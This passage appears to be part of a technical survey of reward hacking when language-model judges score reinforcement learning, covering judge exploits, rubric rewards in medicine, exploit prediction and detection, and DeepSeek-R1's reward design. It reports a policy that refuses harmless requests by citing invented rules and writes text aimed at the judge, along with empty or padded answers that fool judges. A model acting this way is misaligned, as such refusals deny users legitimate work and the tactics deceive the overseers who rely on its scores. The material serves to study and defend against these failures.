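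Policies trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges also got nearly maximal scores from their own judges, but their scores from the reference judge kept rising too, slowly until about 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. With a 1.7B reasoning judge, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and then fell less than with its non-reasoning counterpart, but they still fell.

### What the policy had learned

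Liu and colleagues inspected 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay on personal habits, and cited an invented rule against it. It then added text addressed to the judge, which made the answer look finished and praised the refusal as correct. In the example the paper prints in full, the reference judge treated the rule as genuine, concluded that refusing was right, and gave the answer a 9.

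The late, steep rise fits the discovery of such a strategy. When only a few answers use it, the strategy has little effect on the average score. But those answers get high advantages, so training makes them more common and the average climbs faster. If a judged reward suddenly starts rising faster, that is a good reason to read the answers.

Rewording the judge's instructions, the easiest repair, did not get the reference judge to detect the strategy. Its prompt already warned about manipulative answers. The team changed the prompt's format and structure, described the exact pattern to look for, and added rules to the system message, which gpt-oss-120b is trained to prioritize over other text.

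### High scores on an outside benchmark

The team also tested the policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark in which a model compares each answer with one from a baseline system. On its 250 creative writing prompts, the 8B policy scored 89.6%. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, DeepSeek-R1 89.2% and the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50% by definition. On the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include programming and maths, the policy scored 39.1%.

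A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the benchmark's correction for style, the policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%. Its answers restated the user's request with extra requirements that the answers met. GPT-4.1, the judge for this test, tended to treat those requirements as the user's own, which put the rival answer at a disadvantage.

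Arena-Hard uses a different judge, different prompts and comparisons instead of single scores. The high score here shows that the deception carried over, although a good result on Arena-Hard would normally be evidence that a policy had improved in general. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have. The team did not use Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other default judge. The policies that started from Qwen models scored much lower, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different starting models. A rank on a benchmark scored by a model shows only that the judge preferred the answers, and finding out why requires reading some of them.

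### Which parts of the recipe mattered

To find out why the reasoning judges had done so well by the reference judge's measure, the team varied their training.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
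| 8B, reasoning, low effort | 79.9 | severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, medium effort | 86.0 | better than low effort, worse than high |
| 4B, reasoning, high effort | 85.9 | kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, high effort | 89.3 | kept rising |

Three of these judges have agreement scores of about 86, but the policies trained with them fared very differently. Policies hacked the judge with the highest agreement, which had received rubrics written by the reference judge for each prompt. Rubrics raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9, but they did not make the trained judge resistant to hacking.

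Distillation made the largest difference. Without it, reasoning judges led to the same hacking as non-reasoning ones. The amount of reasoning also mattered. The low-effort judge wrote about 43 tokens before scoring, the medium-effort one 200 and the high-effort one 982. Qwen3-4B, used as a reasoning judge without special training, produced only limited improvement.

Pairwise judges showed the same difference between reasoning and non-reasoning versions. The trained reasoning judge matched 94.8% of the reference judge's choices, and the non-reasoning judge matched 90.0%. Each answer's reward was its win rate against the other answers to the same prompt. The number of comparisons therefore grew with the square of the number of answers per prompt, and training took about six times as long.

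Liu and colleagues take the distillation result as a sign that supervising a judge's reasoning step by step teaches it more than scores alone can. A less encouraging explanation fits the results equally well: a judge that imitates the reference judge's reasoning may also share its weaknesses, so a policy trained to fool one fools both. A judge trained without distillation may have different weaknesses, so the tricks that work on it fail on the reference judge. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly right.

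### Accurate judges with exploitable flaws

As in Baldo's experiment, agreement on a fixed set of answers was a poor guide to what happened in training. The same thing had happened earlier, by accident, in a training run where the judge could see the correct solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. The policy had learned to write only the opening words of a solution, such as "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, consistently marked as correct.

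The team then submitted ten answers with no content, some just a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. They also measured how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
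|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The 72B Qwen judge agreed with people more often than the 7B one but accepted empty answers about five times as often. The smallest Qwen model accepted the fewest empty answers, but only because it could barely judge answers at all, with an agreement of 0.10. Within the Qwen family, the acceptance rate for empty answers rose at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

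Asking the judges to reason was also unreliable. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five attempts, the 72B judge's average fell to 50.9%, but the 7B judge's rose to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt helped more. It cut the 72B judge's rate from 87.6% to zero on school maths, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions.

Master-RM, in the last row, is the team's fix. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. A developer would make this change between runs, by replacing the judge. The ten test answers were not in the new data, so the fix generalised to some extent. However, the team tested it on a fixed list, whereas a policy in training keeps generating new answers that might fool the judge.

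Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, offer a theoretical reason why overall accuracy misleads. In the simplest version of their model, training raises an answer's logit (the number from which the policy computes its probability) at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the policy gives one bad answer 20% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and the judge scores the first 0.1 points above average and the second 1 point above average. The first answer's error is a tenth the size, but its logit initially grows 20 times as fast. An accuracy test that counts every misranked pair equally ignores this difference. Some errors even help, because scoring a common but mediocre answer too low can stop the policy from settling on it. The paper's accuracy measures, which weight errors by their likely harm, usually predicted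 training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

The same theory bounds the effect of errors on improbable answers, but only for a training run of a given length. The guarantee covers answers whose starting probability is below a threshold, which shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. A flaw that is harmless over 300 steps may therefore matter by step 1,000, which is consistent with the late rise that Liu and colleagues saw.

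A judge's accuracy is more useful when no policy is trained against the judge. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, a use that leaves the policy unchanged. In reinforcement learning, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model lineage.

A low accuracy score is still a useful warning. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical, legal and financial tasks with a variety of judges and found that very weak judges could do harm. Among stronger judges, agreement with the reference judges did not reliably predict which would produce better policies. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B had about the same agreement, 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemma produced one of the best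 policies, while the policies trained with Qwen3 8B ended up below their untrained baseline.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

A list of bad answers that a judge accepts doesn't tell a developer which of them a policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this before training by combining how often the policy writes a certain kind of bad answer with how often the judge accepts it:

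exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × share of those accepted

Exposure is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. Each step in the experiment had 256 answers. Suppose 4% of answers show pattern A, which the judge accepts 60% of the time, and 0.3% show pattern B, which it accepts 90% of the time. Exposure is then 6.1 for A and 0.7 for B, so the method predicts that the policy will exploit A first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to B.

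Lyu and colleagues tested how often each of seven judges accepted 14 known types of bad answer, from stray symbols to bare claims of correctness, on 471 maths problems with reference solutions. Their policy, a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model, produced only 19 such answers in 174,760 on its own, so they added the patterns in a short fine-tuning stage, at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates so that each pattern was rare in one starting policy and common in another. They then sampled the fine-tuned policy to measure how often each pattern appeared, and recorded their predictions before training for 300 steps.

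Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in 6, and the one the policy wrote most often came first in 2. The authors also used AUROC to check how well each measure separated exploited patterns from the rest in the 24 runs with their four main judges. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so guessing gives 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974, the judge's acceptance rate 0.937 and the policy's frequency 0.847.

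A judge's overall accuracy scored only 0.379 as a predictor of whether it would resist exploitation, because policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. One judge had an accuracy of 0.979, and policies exploited it in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from had an accuracy of 0.933 and was exploited in only one of three. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers, but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. The smallest judge, the 0.5B xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it.

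All the exploitation happened on hard problems because of how the advantage is calculated. In a group of eight answers, an accepted answer has an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only about 0.7 if it is one of five accepted. On a hard problem, a fake answer is often the only one accepted, so it has a much stronger effect on the policy than it would on an easier problem.

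In six more runs, each with only two planted patterns, exposure correctly identified the first exploit and the range of steps in which it took hold. The team also simulated a patch by repeating four runs with a rule that blocked one pattern, and exposure correctly identified the next exploit in three of them. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, the patch delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern took over.

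The method predicts the first exploit but not later ones, and in several runs a pattern with a higher acceptance rate eventually displaced the first. The evidence comes from one small policy with planted flaws. An audit also needs a list of patterns to check, and the Llama policy's invented rules could be on that list only if someone had already thought of them.

### Whether better judges solve the problem

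In Liu's experiment, larger judges delayed hacking and more reasoning led to higher scores from the reference judge, which might suggest that hacking will disappear as judges improve. Researchers can test this more strictly with maths problems, because they can hide the correct answers from the judge and use them to measure the policy's true accuracy.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on school maths using rewards from judges that had no reference solutions. Within a model family, larger judges were harder to fool. Late in training, a 7B Qwen judge accepted about half of the policies' wrong answers, while the other judges accepted 76–99%. But this resistance did not produce better policies, and no combination of policy and judge raised accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points. During training with the 7B judge, the share of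 the 1.5B policy's answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, while the policy's accuracy stayed at 61%. Direct rewards for correct answers raised this policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so it could have learned more from a reliable reward. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain even with direct rewards, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges.

A stronger judge may also make the same errors as a weaker one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3 model on its own verdicts while a restrictive answer format kept its accuracy low. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its true accuracy stayed near 20%. A 14B judge not used in the training accepted 57% of the wrong answers before training and 77% afterwards. Even when judges from three model families all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong answers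 passed.

Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than using a larger judge. When the judge had to commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 72%. This works if the judge can solve the problem itself and the problem has one correct answer to compare against, which an essay prompt does not. On Arena-Hard's harder prompts, the judge is already instructed to write its own answer first, and the pairwise policy still scored 86.2%.

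Another option is to give the judge an opponent's arguments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash policy on maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. With the judge alone, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined as the policy learned to exploit it. When the policy also learned to act as a critic who argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on checked answers. Hacking happened faster with a weaker judge, but a further round of debate offset this. The critic's reward also came from the judge, and without a word limit the critic wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every prompt. The team therefore limited critiques to 150 words or fewer.

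Most of these judges stayed fixed during a run. The exception was Zhou's, which changed because the same model also wrote the answers, but its training did not aim to make it a better judge. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a separate judge alongside the policy by comparing reference answers with the policy's own, so the target changes during the run. Stronger judges learned better rewards, and longer joint training improved the policy further. The expected answers were numbers, expressions or formulas, which gave the judge little chance to rely on style. With essays, a judge trained this way could learn to recognise the reference texts by their style.

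## Rubric scores in medicine and science

A judge that gives each answer a single overall score must choose what to look for. A rubric lists the criteria for each prompt in advance. These narrow criteria should be easier to judge than overall quality, and a developer can see which ones earned the reward. Much of the research uses medicine and science, where experts can often specify what an answer must include even if no program can check it.

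### How a rubric becomes a reward

Every criterion has a weight, positive for a desirable feature and negative for a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the reward as

R = [ Σ₊ w · g + Σ₋ |w| · (1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is the weight, and g is 1 if the judge finds the feature or fault in the answer and 0 if not. Σ₊ sums over the desirable features, Σ₋ over the faults, and Σ over both. Suppose an answer meets a criterion worth +5, misses one worth +3 and avoids a fault worth −4. Its reward is (5 + 0 + 4)/12 = 0.75. If it had the fault, the reward would be 5/12, or 0.42.

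HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone. Under this formula, the same two answers score 5/8 and 1/8. These scores are lower, but for any one prompt the two formulas differ only by an added constant and a multiplier, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either.

A rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the scoring can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is risky. An answer could do the arithmetic correctly and recommend the full 780 mEq.

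| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | not met | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | not met | not met |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the lower dose | 3 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | 3 | met | met |
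| Says the base deficit means severe acidosis that needs caution | 2 | not met | met |
| Fault: omits the risks of overcorrection | −1 | present | present |
| Reward | | 8/23 = 0.35 | 13/23 = 0.57 |

The lenient judge marks two criteria as met when the answer only half meets them, which raises the reward by more than half. Even the strict judge gives a third of the points to an answer that recommends five times the right dose. Better judging would fix the leniency but would not remove the remaining points, which come from the rubric itself.

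### Gains over a single score

Gunjal's team, at the data company Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 prompts in each field. Language models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The reward stayed fixed during each run, so the experiment compares runs with different targets.

The best results came from showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, rather than from the weighted sum. This improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, compared with a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric. Both are relative gains, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26.

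Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers. In a further test on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained on the plain score got 23.9%, and one trained on a score given with the reference answer in view got 31.7%. Policies trained on rubrics got 35.9% when the rubrics were based on reference answers, but only 32.0% when they were written without them. In another comparison, the policy scored 37.2% with or without the criteria for faults.

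GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, also graded the HealthBench answers in the main comparison, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would have scored well there too. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller, but it is more reliable evidence because those questions have known answers.

### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI and including Gunjal, tested how much of such a gain remains under a stricter judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak judge and a strong judge in both medicine and science. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge in the Meta and Yale experiment. The rubric and judge again stayed fixed within each run.

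A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference judgments. On the untrained model's answers, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the team compared the judge's verdicts with the panel's on 300 test prompts. Their main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only criteria that the policy has just started to get credit for, and gives the share that the panel rejects:

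exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

The exploitation rate is calculated over the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not credit at the previous check. It is the share of their total weight that belongs to criteria all three panel models reject. If the policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and all three models reject only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound because a criterion that even one panel model accepts does not count as exploited. A criterion that the policy loses and later regains counts as new again, so some of the rate may reflect fluctuation rather than a learned trick.

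| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with the weak judge improved at first. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then levelled off while the training judge's reward kept rising. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, did no better. Their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

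HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, followed a similar pattern in the medical runs. The untrained model scored 0.214. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, but its table of scores gives 19%.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

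#### Three kinds of judge error

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described the reason for each in a sentence, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

- Partial credit (36.0%): the criterion asks for several things and the answer has only some of them, as with the lenient judge's verdict on the bicarbonate steps.
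- Reading between the lines (34.6%): the answer never states the required point, or leaves out the required reason for it, and the judge fills the gap.
- Loose matching (29.4%): the answer mentions a related idea or the right general topic, and the judge accepts it in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, both fields and all stages of training. The grading instructions already told judges to accept a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, so this is another case where a plain instruction did not prevent the problem.

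#### How far to trust the panel

The team compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts, using about 3,200 expert labels in each field. They scored agreement out of 100, giving equal weight to the criteria that experts marked as passed and those they marked as failed. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The panel's unanimous verdicts scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and the weak one scored 76.3 and 74.5.

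By this measure, the panel is no closer to the experts than the strong judge is. When the two disagree, the error may be the panel's, so the 15–28% in the strong-judge runs is not a reliable estimate of exploitation. Panel error is less likely to explain the rise in the weak-judge runs, because a steady error rate would not produce a rise. But the experts labelled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from policies that had trained against a judge, and the panel may share blind spots with the judges it checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also did only one training run per setting, so they could not measure variation between runs.

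In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence with a different policy, Qwen3-8B, again using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. In science, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak within 600 steps. The team then tried changing the target during the run. At each step they dropped a random part of every rubric and scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so a trick that satisfies one criterion raises the reward only some of the time. Dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. This study also had only one run per condition.

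### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something that matters. To separate this problem from judge error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. They used the medical run with the strong judge, where judge error was low. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the model from before training on 78.4% when it didn't.

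The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The other three runs showed the same pattern. Overall quality fell about twice as far with the weak judge as with the strong judge in medicine, and about five times as far in science. Even the best model, trained on science with the strong judge, won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

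Even in the comparison without a rubric, the judges had criteria to follow. They were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The correctness score also depended on the number of errors, with one or two earning a 5 and three or four a 3. A longer answer can therefore score lower even if each of its claims is as reliable as before. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but different instructions might have produced a smaller reversal.

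#### Rewards for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts by what they reward. Items that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting style, made up 90.2% of the weight. Items that reward the absence of something, such as errors or invented details, made up 8.6%. It is easy to list facts an answer should include but impossible to list every way it might mislead or ramble.

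During training, the share of presence items the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its rate on absence items fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages. Answers that met more presence items tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but meeting presence items had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were wrong. The extra mistakes therefore seem to come from making more claims, not from each claim becoming less reliable. The researchers stress that these results are correlational. Showing that the balance of the rubrics causes the decline would require changing the reward and training again.

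#### Changing the reward and training again

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, did so with the same policy and the same medical rubrics. They call the usual reward recall, because it measures how much of the desired content an answer covers. They added precision, the share of an answer's sentences that are both correct and needed for some criterion, and combined the two as

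reward = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

where P is precision, R is recall and β sets how much recall counts. With β at 1, an answer with recall of 0.8 and precision of 0.2 gets 0.32, and one with 0.7 and 0.6 gets 0.65. Padding an answer to cover one more criterion now costs more than it earns.

The policy's win rate against the untrained model rose from 10.6% with the usual reward to 68.0% with the new term, with similar coverage of the rubric and answers less than half as long. Only the reward changed between these runs, so this is causal evidence that the missing penalties matter. Part of the gain follows by definition, because the comparison used the instructions from Mahmoud's experiment, which favour the qualities that the new term rewards.

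*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem more to adding up the criteria. In a weighted sum, a policy can make up for missing the main decision by earning easier points elsewhere. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with three random seeds. On HealthBench, coverage of the detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria about whether the answer gets the main decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

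Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone does not explain it. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third. In the bicarbonate example, putting the four criteria about the calculation and dose into one group would cut the lenient judge's reward from 0.57 to 0.22. Showing the judge the whole list and asking for a single score, the method that had worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, recovered nearly 40%. The study's full method uses groups and adds to each a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

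The reversal does not occur everywhere. In the same study, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy's creative writing and dialogue. For science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of pairs and another in 1%, so relying on any single judge is risky. People have also confirmed gains from rubric training in at least one case. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine learning experts preferred the trained model's research plans in 70% of their annotations.

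#### Length and the HealthBench scores

HealthBench scores also depend on rubrics, so longer answers can raise them. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, corrects for length by subtracting c · (length − 2,000) from each score, with length in characters. The constant c is 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset, and 0.0000294 for a version called HealthBench Professional.

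In Mahmoud's medical run with the strong judge, the HealthBench score rose from 0.212 to 0.308 while the average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Adjusting for the extra length would subtract 0.108 with the larger constant, which is more than the gain of 0.096, and 0.040 with the smaller one. Neither constant was set for the full benchmark, so this check is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement may come from longer answers.

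### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. They found one based on the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own answers, which they call the self-internalization gap.

The researchers add the rubric to the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each prompt. They then calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy gives these answers, once with the rubric in the instructions and once without it. The gap is the average without the rubric minus the average with it. If an answer averages −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of answer without the rubric as it would with it.

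This works because the panel gives high scores to answers written with the rubric in view. In the medical run with the weak judge, it scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's ordinary answers, written without the rubric, never scored above 0.38. Even before training, the model scored higher with the rubric than it ever did without it. If the policy starts learning tricks that fool the judge, its ordinary answers stop becoming more like the ones written with the rubric.

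In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it, so it gave no reason to stop. In the three medical runs with weak judges, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, a small improvement over the 0.45–1.81% lost by stopping where the training reward was highest.

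The gap measures progress towards answers that satisfy the rubric, so developers cannot use it to find faults in the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training. A developer who relied on it would have kept the final medical policy, which the panel rated worse than the untrained model when judging without the rubric.

### Planting known biases

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy begins to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a testbed called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge scores an answer against the rubric as usual. Another looks only for a planted feature, and adds a bonus if it finds it:

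reward = ordinary score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy trains on the sum, while the researchers track the two parts separately. They planted four biases, one per run: towards certain words, a warm closing tone, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. Each bias stayed the same throughout its run.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs. The team considered exploitation to have started once the bonus was a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers.

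| Planted bias | Instruction-following prompts | Health prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Certain words | step 116 | step 91 |
| Warm tone | not exploited | step 68 |
| Three-part format | step 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | step 478 | step 460 |

All the biases earned the same bonus, so its size cannot explain why the policy took four times as long to exploit some as others. Wang and colleagues found that the policy exploited a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does. For the instruction-following prompts, the ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise, which matches the order in which the policy exploited them. A feature common in good answers spreads along with them before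 the policy has learned anything about the bonus. The pattern is based on only six runs, though it held when the team changed the size of the bonus.

Exploitation also reduced the policy's skill. On HealthBench, training with the ordinary judge alone raised the score from the untrained model's 42.8 to 47.4, while training with an added bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard was again a poor measure of this loss. The policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3, although its score on an instruction-following test had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7.

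Because the starting points are known, CHERRL can also test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training log, which contains prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early and late answers, guesses what the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature appears at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread. It detected exploitation in all six runs and dated its start to within 20 steps on average, for about five cents per run. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 to 70 steps on average, depending on the underlying model. A simpler monitor, which read a few answers and their reasoning at 16 fixed points and judged each point separately, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

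The comparison used only runs in which the policy had exploited the judge, so the results do not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted features were also easy to see and count once someone thought to look for them. A stock closing phrase is much easier to find than a medical answer that covers every rubric item but recommends the wrong dose.

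## DeepSeek-R1: judged rewards only in the last 400 steps

A developer who doubts that a judge will stay reliable through a long run can use it for only a short part of the run. DeepSeek did this with R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps and used rewards from learned reward models only in the last 400. DeepSeek planned this change in the training target, which took place within a single run.

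Before that stage, DeepSeek had fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand worked examples and trained it by reinforcement learning on questions that a program could mark. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of them. The final stage started from this model and used only reasoning questions for 1,300 steps. In the last 400 steps, the batches also included general requests, which the reward models scored. This change added rewards for new kinds of request but left the rewards for existing ones, such as maths questions, the same.

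### The two reward models

The first reward model scores helpfulness. Its labels came from DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model. V3 compared pairs of answers under the Arena-Hard benchmark's instructions, choosing one of five verdicts. Because model judges can favour whichever answer comes first, V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the results and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the whole dataset, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favour longer answers. This left 66,000 pairs.

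The filter removes doubtful labels, but also pairs of answers that are close in quality. In training, the reward model has to rank answers that a single policy wrote to the same prompt, and many of those differ only slightly.

DeepSeek trained the second reward model, which scores safety, on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe under the company's guidelines. It scores each answer individually. It scores both the reasoning and the final text meant for the user, whereas the helpfulness model scores only the final text, to limit interference with the reasoning.

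### How the scores joined the rule-based rewards

DeepSeek writes the reward for the final stage as a sum:

reward = reasoning + general + language

The reasoning term applies to questions with checkable answers and gives equal weight to correctness and use of the required format. The general term adds the format score to a score from one of the two reward models, one for the helpfulness set and the other for the safety set. The language term is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language.

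No answer gets both a correctness score and a helpfulness score, so the judge's score cannot outweigh a test suite's result on the same prompt. The two kinds of reward can conflict only indirectly, because both are used to update the same parameters.

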